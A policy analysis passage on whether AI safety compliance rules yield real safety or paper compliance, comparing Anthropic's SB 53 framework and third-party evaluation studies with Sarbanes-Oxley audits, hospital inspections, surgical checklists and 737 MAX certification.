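On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). When Anthropic published the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, it explained that the framework covers SB 53 and other regulations, while its separate Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

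The split may protect the working policy. Laws have their own definitions and lists of topics, and Anthropic wanted to keep its policy focused on the dangers it considers most important. It amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, which would probably have been harder if each change had also altered a legal document.

But the split also gives Anthropic a reason to promise less in its legally enforceable framework. As Anthropic noted when it endorsed SB 53, the bill makes developers accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, with monetary penalties. A cautious lawyer would put modest commitments in the legal document and leave ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices later. Two months later, it openly dropped the pause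 commitment from the policy it had described as voluntary. If Illinois auditors examine only the legal framework, they will not review changes like that.

The two documents also cover different dangers. The compliance framework includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, while Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy had removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. The compliance framework adds to safety if staff test seriously for these dangers because the law requires it, but it is a paper layer if they just write a few pages for the regulator and think no more about it. As evidence against a paper layer, Anthropic described a single set of risk tests as serving both frameworks in the safety documentation for its model Mythos 5.1. The legal document therefore refers to work that staff actually do, although they might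 have done the same work without it.

### What companies do with outsiders' findings

Evidence from beyond Anthropic is broader but less detailed. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined how companies responded to outside tests. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 179 that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

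The study counted a company as responding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A developer that fixed the problem the next day without telling anyone would count as unresponsive, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often companies ignored a danger. The study does show that outsiders usually cannot tell whether their warnings had any effect, which is a strong argument for requiring companies to reply.

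Outsiders also do a minority of the testing that companies report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in the safety documents for 75 frontier models and classed 68% of them as internal. Some of the remaining evaluators received funding from the developers they help to evaluate, according to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*

The new disclosure laws have not yet made this question much easier to answer. Before SB 53 took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so outsiders cannot compare these with other evidence. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's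 Risk Reports contained broadly the same information as the reports that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice call for. If so, one analysis could serve all three, which would limit the extra paperwork, but the reports would be no more reliable than that analysis.

### What would prove it?

Proof of paper compliance would require evidence that what a developer wrote differed from what its staff did. Anthropic's weak tests from the policy's first year do not qualify, because the company disclosed the weakness. Good proof would be a signed report claiming that staff had used the best available techniques, alongside computer logs showing that they had not.

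If outsiders found that a model had a dangerous ability the company had ruled out, that would be weaker evidence of box-ticking, since honest people also design poor tests. The evidence would be much stronger if messages showed that staff knew of a better test and skipped it because the framework did not require it.

Drafts could reveal the kind of pressure Karnofsky described. For example, staff might conclude in an early draft of a risk assessment that a model had crossed a threshold, then conclude the opposite in the final version after a meeting about the consequences of crossing it but no new tests. Anthropic's policy requires staff to send internal feedback on each Risk Report to the chief executive, so an auditor with good access would at least know which records to ask for.

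It would be harder to show that documentation had crowded out better work. Timesheets could show that staff spent more hours on records after an audit requirement began, but not whether safety suffered. A fall in the number of problems staff found would also be inconclusive, because the models might have become safer. A developer could get a better answer by planting known faults in test models and counting how many its safety team caught before and after the requirement took effect.

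## What did Sarbanes-Oxley control audits cost and achieve?

Since 2004, American law has required large public companies to hire an auditor to check their internal controls as well as their accounts. These audits are a close precedent for the ones Illinois will require of AI developers, and there is better evidence about them than there is so far from AI companies. Companies that discover serious errors in their published accounts must correct them in public, so researchers can compare an auditor's opinion of the controls with the errors disclosed later. The audits cost far more than the regulator first estimated, and costs fell after it simplified the rules. Most executives thought their companies' controls had improved. But in one study of companies that had to correct their accounts, auditors had approved the controls at about two-thirds.

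### What Section 404 added

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after publishing badly misleading accounts, and the telecoms company WorldCom followed in 2002. Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess each year whether their company's controls over financial reporting work, and to publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's independent auditor to give an opinion on the controls. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, oversees the PCAOB.

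Companies already had a legal duty to keep adequate accounting controls, as the SEC acknowledged when it published its rules (Federal Register, 2003). Section 404 mainly added a duty to show that the controls worked. Its cost is therefore largely the cost of proving that they work, although it also includes the cost of fixing controls to meet the existing legal duty.

### One control, from description to sign-off

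Suppose a company requires two people to approve every payment over $10,000, so that no employee can pay a fake supplier alone. To satisfy Section 404(a), the company writes down the risk, the staff who may approve payments, the software they use and the record that each approval leaves. A tester then assesses whether the control would stop a fake invoice if everyone followed it, and checks 25 payments to see whether they did. For each payment, the tester saves the invoice, the two approvals and the bank record, for a total of 100 documents.

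The approvals mean little if the wrong people can give them, so the tester also checks who has access to the software and whether staff who left have lost theirs. If a payment has only one approval, the tester writes a memo explaining what caused the lapse and how serious it is. A manager signs off the file, and the company's leaders rely on it and the files for all the other controls when they write their annual statement. They are not allowed to call the controls effective if they know of a material weakness, a flaw that could let a large error into the published accounts.

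Under Section 404(b), the auditor repeats much of this work. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the agency that audits the government for Congress, explains that auditors must test both the design of the controls and how they operate. This includes controls they would normally skip in an audit of the accounts alone. If the auditor tests another 25 payments, this one control produces 200 documents, and a company with 300 similar controls would produce 60,000. The auditor also has to record why those payments were a reasonable choice, because PCAOB inspectors may later read the file.

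These documents show that two people approved each payment, but not that either of them read the invoice. Someone who clicks through 50 approvals without reading leaves the same record as a careful colleague. Still, the tester may discover that one employee knows both passwords, or that nobody ever set up the second approval. Such gaps matter because a lack of controls was the most common contributor to fraud, at 32%, in a 2024 Association of Certified Fraud Examiners report that GAO cites. People overriding existing controls came next, at 19%.

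### The first estimate and the first bills

The SEC (2003) estimated that Section 404(a) would take 383 hours of work per annual report and cost an average of $91,000 per company, or $1.24 billion in total. The estimate left out the auditor's fee under Section 404(b), which many commenters had warned might be substantial. The SEC also expected many companies to spend more than the average in their first year.

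Companies then reported much higher costs. An early study estimated an average of about $7.8 million for Fortune 1000 companies, according to Compliance Week. That is more than 80 times the SEC's figure, which averaged over some 13,600 companies, many of them small, and excluded auditor costs, so the two are not directly comparable.

The SEC's 2009 survey of financial executives allows a better comparison. Among companies that complied only with Section 404(a), which were mostly small, the median cost before the SEC and PCAOB reformed the rules in 2007 was $111,000. The SEC's estimate was close for the typical small company, but some paid far more, which raised the mean to $425,000. Companies that complied with both parts of Section 404 spent an average of $2.87 million, about half of it on each part. For them, Section 404(a) alone cost roughly 15 times the average the SEC had estimated,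 even after some years of practice. Their largest expense was their own employees' time.

### From exhaustive testing to testing by risk

The PCAOB issued its first rules for these audits, Auditing Standard 2, in 2004. The SEC had not yet told managers how to assess their own controls, so many companies used the auditors' rules instead. Companies complained to Congress that the standard imposed the same onerous procedures on everyone and made them duplicate work. Auditors had little reason to skip a control, because they were unlikely to be punished for testing too many and would find it hard to explain an untested one to an inspector if a fraud came to light.

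Auditing Standard 5 replaced Auditing Standard 2 in 2007. Auditors now start from the accounts, ask where a serious error is most likely, and concentrate on the controls that should catch it. If most of a company's money goes out through large payments, they test the two-person approval for those payments carefully and may barely test the controls on petty cash. The PCAOB also removed procedures it considered unnecessary, and the SEC issued separate guidance for managers.

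The SEC's survey compared costs in the years before and after these reforms:

| Companies | Mean before | Mean after | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with 404(a) and 404(b) | $2.87m | $2.33m | $1.19m | $1.04m |
| Complying with both, under $75m in publicly held shares | $769,000 | $690,000 | $579,000 | $439,000 |
| Complying with 404(a) only | $425,000 | $336,000 | $111,000 | $162,000 |

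The mean cost of full compliance fell by 19% after the reform, and executives expected it to fall to $2.03 million the next year. The fall was not statistically significant for the smallest companies, which had complained most about the burden.

Companies get better at compliance with practice, which could explain some of the fall. But the SEC also found that companies in their second year of full compliance paid significantly less after the reforms than companies at the same stage had paid before them, so practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among companies in their first year, the average fall was not significant.

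Some of the reported saving may also reflect how executives divided up the audit fee. Auditors examine the accounts and the controls together and rarely bill for them separately, so executives have to guess how much of the fee belongs to each. The *FEI Survey*, from an association of financial executives, reported that average Section 404 costs fell again in 2007, to $1.7 million. Yet the total fees that companies paid their auditors rose by 1.8%. SEC staff looked again in 2011 and found a statistically significant fall in compliance costs, including audit fees, after the new standard. None of these figures can show whether the cheaper audits were also weaker.

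### Inspectors and their demand for documents

Auditors and financial executives told GAO costs had risen again because PCAOB inspectors were raising more low-level issues and requiring more documentation. A member of one company's audit committee said auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. Over that time the audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, which the member considered out of proportion to the company's growth.

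PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed since 2007. Broader data offer little support for the complaint. GAO found no significant change in audit fees from 2019 to 2023 in a sample of 98 companies, and annual surveys by the consultancy Protiviti found internal compliance costs roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. The people complaining were also mostly those the PCAOB inspects or those who pay for the audits. Still, their explanation is plausible. An inspector who arrives months later can judge an audit only from its file, so even an auditor who has done good work has to spend more time recording it.

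The six largest audit firms did better in the PCAOB's latest inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). They may have improved their audits, or only the way they document them.

### Why small companies got exemptions

Much of the work of proving that controls function does not depend on a company's size. In Protiviti's 2023 survey, companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million internally on compliance, while those above $10 billion spent around $1.8 million. A company ten times as large might therefore pay less than twice as much.

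The SEC repeatedly postponed Section 404 for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's opinion, though not from assessing their own controls. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies from the auditor's opinion for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with low revenue.

In GAO's sample, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. An older study that GAO cites found that fees rose by more than 50% for companies that came under the rule between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for those already covered. The samples differ, but coming under the rule seems to have raised fees much more in the early years.

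Whether the audits are worth it for small companies is disputed. In the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, Peter Iliev examined companies with $50 million to $100 million in publicly held shares. Companies just above and just below the rule's $75 million threshold should otherwise be similar, so comparing them is a better test of the rule than comparing very large companies with start-ups. According to the SEC's summary, the study found significant costs for small firms and suggested that these outweighed the benefits.

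A sharp threshold also gives a company just below it a reason to stay there. Others can escape by leaving the stock market. Insurance Journal (2006) reported a RAND Corporation study which found that private firms became 53% more likely to buy small public companies in the first year after the Act, compared with similar foreign companies. The effect appeared only among companies worth less than about $20 million and had disappeared after five quarters. No company had gone through a Section 404(b) control audit by then, so the study measured a reaction to the whole Act, perhaps including fear of the coming audits.

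Compliance may also have displaced other work. One study in GAO's review found that lower compliance costs after the 2012 exemption let companies invest more in research and development. Small biotech companies told the SEC that they would spend the savings from a wider exemption on scientists and clinical trials, although they were lobbying for that exemption at the time. Several audit committee members told GAO that a delay had another benefit, because it gave young companies time to build their controls before an auditor tested them.

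### Did companies' accounts improve?

In the SEC's 2009 survey, 73% of executives said compliance had improved their company's controls, and 48% said it had improved the company's ability to prevent and detect fraud. These executives had little reason to overstate the rule's benefits. Most of those who answered an optional question about costs and benefits thought the costs were greater. Most also saw no effect on their ability to raise money. SEC staff separately interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of company accounts, who generally said the rule had raised their confidence and led managers to fix weaknesses sooner.

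Restatements, or corrections to published accounts, are harder to interpret. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 4.0% of the newly listed companies exempt under the 2012 law made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that needed an auditor's opinion. But the rate for other exempt companies was 2.5%, slightly below the mid-sized group's. If the opinion alone explained the difference, both exempt groups should have restated more often than the mid-sized group. Newly listed companies tend to be young, and young companies may make more mistakes with or without an auditor's opinion.

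Exempt companies also made 62% of restatements in 2023, more than their share of all companies. That comparison has the same problem, because exempt companies tend to be smaller and have less developed controls. An audit can also increase restatements by uncovering errors.

In 2011, SEC staff concluded that Section 404 made financial reporting more reliable, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011). They found no specific evidence that the savings from exempting more companies would justify the loss of protection for investors. They were considering companies with between $75 million and $250 million in publicly held shares, which overlaps with the range that Iliev studied. The disagreement may arise partly because a company pays for its own audit, while investors and lenders benefit from being able to trust accounts in general.

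Investors may pay more for shares when they have that trust. A 2017 study cited by GAO found that newly listed companies with reduced disclosure duties sold their shares at a larger discount than similar companies did before the 2012 law, which implies that raising money cost them more. The law relaxed several disclosure rules at once, so the study can't show how much of the discount came from the missing audit.

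### Clean opinions before bad accounts

A control audit should warn investors before the accounts go wrong. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. Auditors had reported ineffective controls at 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which auditors revised only after the problem was public.

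Control failures are easier to see after an error has come to light. GAO examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, and in 93 of them the company's managers said its controls had been ineffective. Managers may admit this almost automatically, since it is hard to defend controls that have just let a large error through. But the admissions also suggest that an auditor's approval is weak evidence that the controls would catch the next error.

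The study includes only companies that restated their accounts, so the 66% does not measure how often control audits fail overall. A company is left out if its auditor finds a weakness and the company fixes it before an error reaches the accounts. The audits might therefore prevent many errors and still have a poor record among the companies in the study.

Investors seem to learn more from an unfavourable opinion. In a 2017 study of 127 frauds, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of them, or 28%. Such reports helped to predict the discovery of fraud within the next three years. They were less useful for predicting errors in general. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, found in 2024 that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements.

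### The 2026 retreat

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt most public companies from the auditor's opinion. Only companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares would need one, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. National Law Review reported the SEC's estimate that the requirement would then cover 19.2% of some 6,000 companies, which account for 93.5% of the value of all publicly held shares. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect the most money with the least work, but it helps little if the errors are concentrated in small companies.

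Georgiev (2026), a law professor who supports simpler categories, objected that Congress had designed the exemption for newly listed companies as a transition period. The proposal would make lighter duties the permanent default for about 81% of companies.

The PCAOB is also loosening its supervision of audit firms. In June it proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September it voted to ease its quality-control standard, and the SEC approved the amendments in November (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Umesh (2026) does not list the standard for control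 audits among the projects on the PCAOB's updated agenda (*PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input*), so the 2007 approach will probably stay for the companies that still need these audits.

### Accounts and AI models

An Illinois auditor who assesses an AI developer's internal controls will do much the same job as an auditor under Section 404(b). Both are paid by the company they examine and rely heavily on its records. The early years of Section 404 suggest that the first AI audits will be expensive and overly thorough, because auditors will not yet know what they can safely leave out. Those years also suggest that regulators can reduce the cost later without abandoning the audit.

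The comparison between accounting and AI safety is weakest on what the controls are meant to achieve. Accounting has settled rules for deciding whether a company has reported its revenue correctly, and an auditor who doubts a payment can trace it to a bank account. Two-person approval also guards against a familiar kind of fraud. AI developers have no agreed way to decide how dangerous a model is, and a control that worked on the last model may miss a new kind of behaviour in the next. Brundage and colleagues, who want a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, say that even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are nascent. An AI auditor can use accounting methods to check that the head of safety signed a test report, but not to check that the number in the report is right.

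AI systems can also change faster than financial controls. Auditors judge financial controls as of the end of the year, which is reasonable for a payment process that changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system could make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

Researchers will also find it harder to learn whether AI audits work. They could evaluate Section 404 because thousands of companies publish accounts and dozens or hundreds restate them every year. There are few frontier developers, and the catastrophes their frameworks address have not happened. If an auditor wrongly approves a developer's controls, there may be no equivalent of a restatement to reveal the mistake.

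## What happened when hospitals were inspected and given checklists?

Hospitals record how many of their patients die, so researchers can check whether an inspection or a required form made anyone safer. In the United States, patients admitted during a surprise inspection were slightly less likely to die. Deaths fell by about half at eight hospitals that adopted a short surgical checklist, but they did not clearly fall across Ontario after the province made hospitals publish how often they used one. Observers elsewhere have found that surgical teams often record steps they did not carry out.

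### Fewer deaths in inspection weeks

The Joint Commission, an independent body, accredits most American hospitals. Its inspectors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and check how carefully staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes, according to Miller in *Under Scrutiny*. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation and, in extreme cases, close.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Hospitals do not know when the inspectors will come, so the two groups should be very similar. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, using records from Medicare, the government insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. About 245,000 admissions fell in inspection weeks and 1.46 million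 in the surrounding weeks.

Within 30 days, 7.03% of the patients from inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the estimated gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the patients from inspection weeks, with a margin of error from about 25 to 540. To test whether the gap was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The fall was larger with the real dates than with 99.5% of the shuffled ones. It was largest in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate dropped from 6.41% to 5.93%.

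The benefit disappeared soon after the inspectors left, and it did not seem to come from the things they were checking. Infections that better hand-washing might prevent were no rarer in inspection weeks, and neither were pressure ulcers. The researchers suspected that staff were more alert, and Barnett compared them to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. But this is a guess, because the study used insurance records rather than observing staff at work. Hospitals might also have put more people on the wards that week.

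Fewer patients died during inspection weeks, even though the burden of compliance should be greatest then. Jena had thought the visits might do harm, because they are "an enormous fire drill" that could distract staff from patients. In terms of the two-task model, inspections seem to have increased effort on work the inspectors were not checking, rather than crowding it out. However, staff may not be able to sustain that effort beyond a week, and the study did not measure the burden of preparing for inspections during the rest of the year.

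### Does accreditation make a hospital safer?

An American hospital can choose a state inspection instead of paying for accreditation. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. Among surgical patients, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for the medical conditions, but their patients rated them slightly lower.

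Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. The difference for medical patients had a P value of 0.03, which would normally count as statistically significant, but they had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 because they were making four comparisons. The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini objected in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019) that a difference of 0.4 percentage points across more than three million patients would mean 12,000 fewer deaths. That is correct if accreditation caused the difference, which the study could not establish. The result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that accreditation does nothing.

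The two sides also disagree about which way the comparison is biased. Lam and colleagues thought that hospitals with more money would tend to choose accreditation, making accreditation look better than it is. Pellegrini thought the comparison would make accreditation look worse, because large hospitals treat the sickest patients. Lam and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, teaching status and patients' other illnesses, but insurance claims do not show how ill someone was on arrival. There were also few large state-inspected hospitals to compare. Only four had 400 or more beds, compared with 403 of those the Joint Commission accredited.

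Both groups of hospitals were inspected, and the state inspections were more frequent. The study therefore provides some evidence about whether a hospital should pay for a private inspector, but very little about whether inspection works.

Research on accreditation more generally tends to show a benefit. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a literature review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five did not, and none found overall harm. But this count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes after hospitals gained accreditation. It compared the same hospitals before and after, so a general improvement in care could explain some of the fall. *Hospital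 accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a controlled comparison over time and found no significant improvement in care. It also found a possible rise in deaths, which the researchers could not explain.

### The eight-hospital checklist study

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team stops three times to go through the items aloud. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the difficult steps and the likely blood loss, and someone confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles and sponges.

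Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

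The hospitals got much more than a checklist. The researchers first measured how each hospital performed and told a local leader where it was weak. That leader introduced the checklist with management's backing, and the researchers supplied a training video, held a conference call and visited in person. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays had been common. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%.

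Haynes and colleagues also tracked six basic safety steps, and complications fell at two hospitals where the share of patients receiving all six did not change. One hospital completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new conversations may have helped, which the researchers could not measure, or something else may have been improving. The other hospital did not complete all six steps for any patient in either period, so a reviewer who required every step would have failed it. But the share of its patients who were given antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest improvement of any hospital.

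Critics wondered whether staff had just worked harder because they were in a study. The researchers replied that complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this only partly answers the critics, since staff knew about the study either way. Another objection was that surgery might have been getting safer anyway, but the study took less than a year, which leaves little time for a general trend to halve deaths.

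Better evidence on that point comes from SURPASS, a longer checklist that also covers care before and after the operation. After hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients, while nothing changed at comparable hospitals without it, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017).

### Ontario's mandate

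The WHO estimated that worldwide use of its checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and health authorities adopted it quickly. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

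| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |
| Introduction | Local leader, feedback on weaknesses, visit from researchers | Public reporting of use, no required team training |
| Evidence of use | Six safety steps all completed for 57% of patients, up from 34% | Hospitals reported at least 98% use |

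The fall in deaths was not statistically significant, and no individual hospital had a significant change. The study was large enough to rule out anything close to the halving of deaths seen in 2009, but not a smaller benefit. Its results fit anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the measured fall was real, it saved about 64 lives in three months, which would easily justify a few minutes of talking before each operation.

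Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was less than half that of the eight hospitals, and about 60% of its operations were on patients who went home the same day. Even in the 2009 study, the fall in deaths at hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. But the smaller room to improve explains only part of the difference, because complications at those rich-country hospitals did fall significantly, while Ontario's hardly changed. Among Ontario's emergency patients, who were at much higher risk, deaths fell only from 4.51% to 4.12%, which was also not significant.

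Poor implementation might explain the disappointing Ontario results, but a general improvement in surgery cannot, since it would have made them look better. Almost all the hospitals ran an educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training, and Urbach and colleagues accepted that staff may not have used the checklist properly. The reported compliance figures suggested that they had, but the Harvard public health researcher Leape doubted those figures in an editorial on the study, excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

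### What teams did and what they recorded

Interviews from the time support those doubts. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) draws on 2011 interviews with 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario. Interviewees said that staff reviewed the checklist inconsistently and often marked it complete when it was not. A surgeon at an Ontario teaching hospital said nurses tended to tick it off because "otherwise the manager will say how come this case went ahead". A nurse who falsely marked the checklist complete avoided that awkward conversation and also kept the hospital's published score high.

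Many hospitals had announced the checklist with little more than a memo or a letter. Some rewrote it to suit what staff already did, which removed the moments when the whole team was supposed to talk. Interviewees also complained about the paperwork. Another Ontario surgeon said documentation had "dramatically increased" and taken time from patients, though the study did not measure how much. Others described benefits, such as better use of antibiotics and fewer mislabelled specimens. Only a small fraction of those invited took part, so the interviews show how false records came about but not how common they were.

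*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations, recorded in one operating room at a Copenhagen hospital in 2021, with the patients' electronic records. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, while the video showed that they had completed 47%. The final pause took place in 36 of the 45 operations, but the records showed it in about 42.

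The researchers counted an item as complete only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse's silent check of a patient's wristband would not have counted. That standard is strict, but the checklist exists to make people say these things to each other. Staff had also agreed to the filming, which probably made them more careful if it changed their behaviour at all.

Studies elsewhere found similar results. Colorado hospitals reported that they used checklists as standard practice, but trained observers at ten of them found that compliance fell short (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). In research for the US healthcare research agency AHRQ (2024), observers found that teams completed at least 80% of the items in only about half of operations. Teams did better when the surgeon supported the checklist.

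### Why the same checklist works in one hospital and not another

The antibiotics item shows how the results can differ so much. Suppose a ward often forgets to give patients their antibiotics. Before the first cut, a nurse asks whether the patient has had them, the anaesthetist says no, and everyone waits while the patient gets them. After this happens several times, the hospital moves the job to the operating room. The checklist has prevented some infections directly and exposed a fault that managers could fix.

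In a second hospital, the nurse fills in the form on a computer while the surgeon is already cutting. The record looks the same as the first hospital's, but nobody asked the question, so nobody discovered the missing dose. A published completion rate would not reveal this decoupling. In a third hospital, patients almost always get their antibiotics on time already, so staff can follow the checklist perfectly and still prevent very few infections.

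If this account is right, patients should do better when the team actually completes the checklist. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell for those patients, but not for patients whose checklists were partly complete or blank. The checklist doesn't explain all of that difference, because a team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death may skip it, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

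Blaming poor implementation can also become a way to explain away any bad result for the checklist. To avoid this, researchers need to measure how well teams use the checklist before they know which patients died. They also need to assign it at random, and Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomised trial had yet shown that it worked. *Safety of surgery*, an assessment of meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), found consistent reports that the checklist reduced deaths and complications, but rated confidence in those results as critically low.

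### Inspections, checklists and mandates

The medical evidence for surprise inspections is fairly good, though the effect is small and brief. It supports frequent visits at unpredictable times by inspectors who watch people work. The Illinois audits of AI developers will be annual, and each company will hire its own auditor, so staff will probably know when to take extra care. An auditor could make the audit more like these hospital inspections by asking to watch a safety test that is already under way.

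Checklists probably help where staff are missing important steps and someone has the authority to fix the problems a checklist reveals. An AI developer could use one to make sure nobody forgets a known test. It would be less useful for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Unlike surgeons, who already know which omissions kill patients, AI developers often don't know which omissions are dangerous.

The evidence for mandates is the weakest. Ontario hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but patients' survival did not clearly improve, and the reporting system gave hospitals a reason to tick the box whatever had happened in the operating room. The province never checked the reports against what teams were doing, so its experience does not show that every mandate would fail. The Copenhagen researchers needed only 45 recorded operations to find that the records were badly wrong. A regulator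 that requires AI developers to document their tests could similarly choose a few reports at random and compare them with the computer logs.

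## What do aircraft certification and airline audits show?

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to prove to a regulator that the design meets the safety rules, and much of the proof is on paper. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, although the American regulator had approved the design. Those crashes are a reason to distrust approved documents. But a missing document contributed to another accident in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had removed the panel's bolts without creating the record that would have led to an inspection.

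### How an aircraft gets its certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. It agrees with the manufacturer on which rules apply, and the manufacturer produces analyses and test results to show that the design meets them. The analyses include safety assessments, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and classify how serious each failure would be. Someone must then formally find that the design complies.

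That person is often an employee of the manufacturer. Some Boeing engineers make these findings on the FAA's behalf, which gives the agency access to expertise it may lack. Most aviation regulators delegate work this way, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study of the MAX by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. The FAA keeps some decisions for itself and is supposed to supervise the rest.

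A manufacturer that modifies an old aircraft design must reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The rest can stay under older rules. The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of a plane first certified in 1967. The FAA let Boeing leave out a modern system that helps pilots prioritise warnings because it accepted that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

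### How MCAS changed and its documents did not

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that automatically pushes the nose down when its angle to the oncoming air is too high. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors for that angle.

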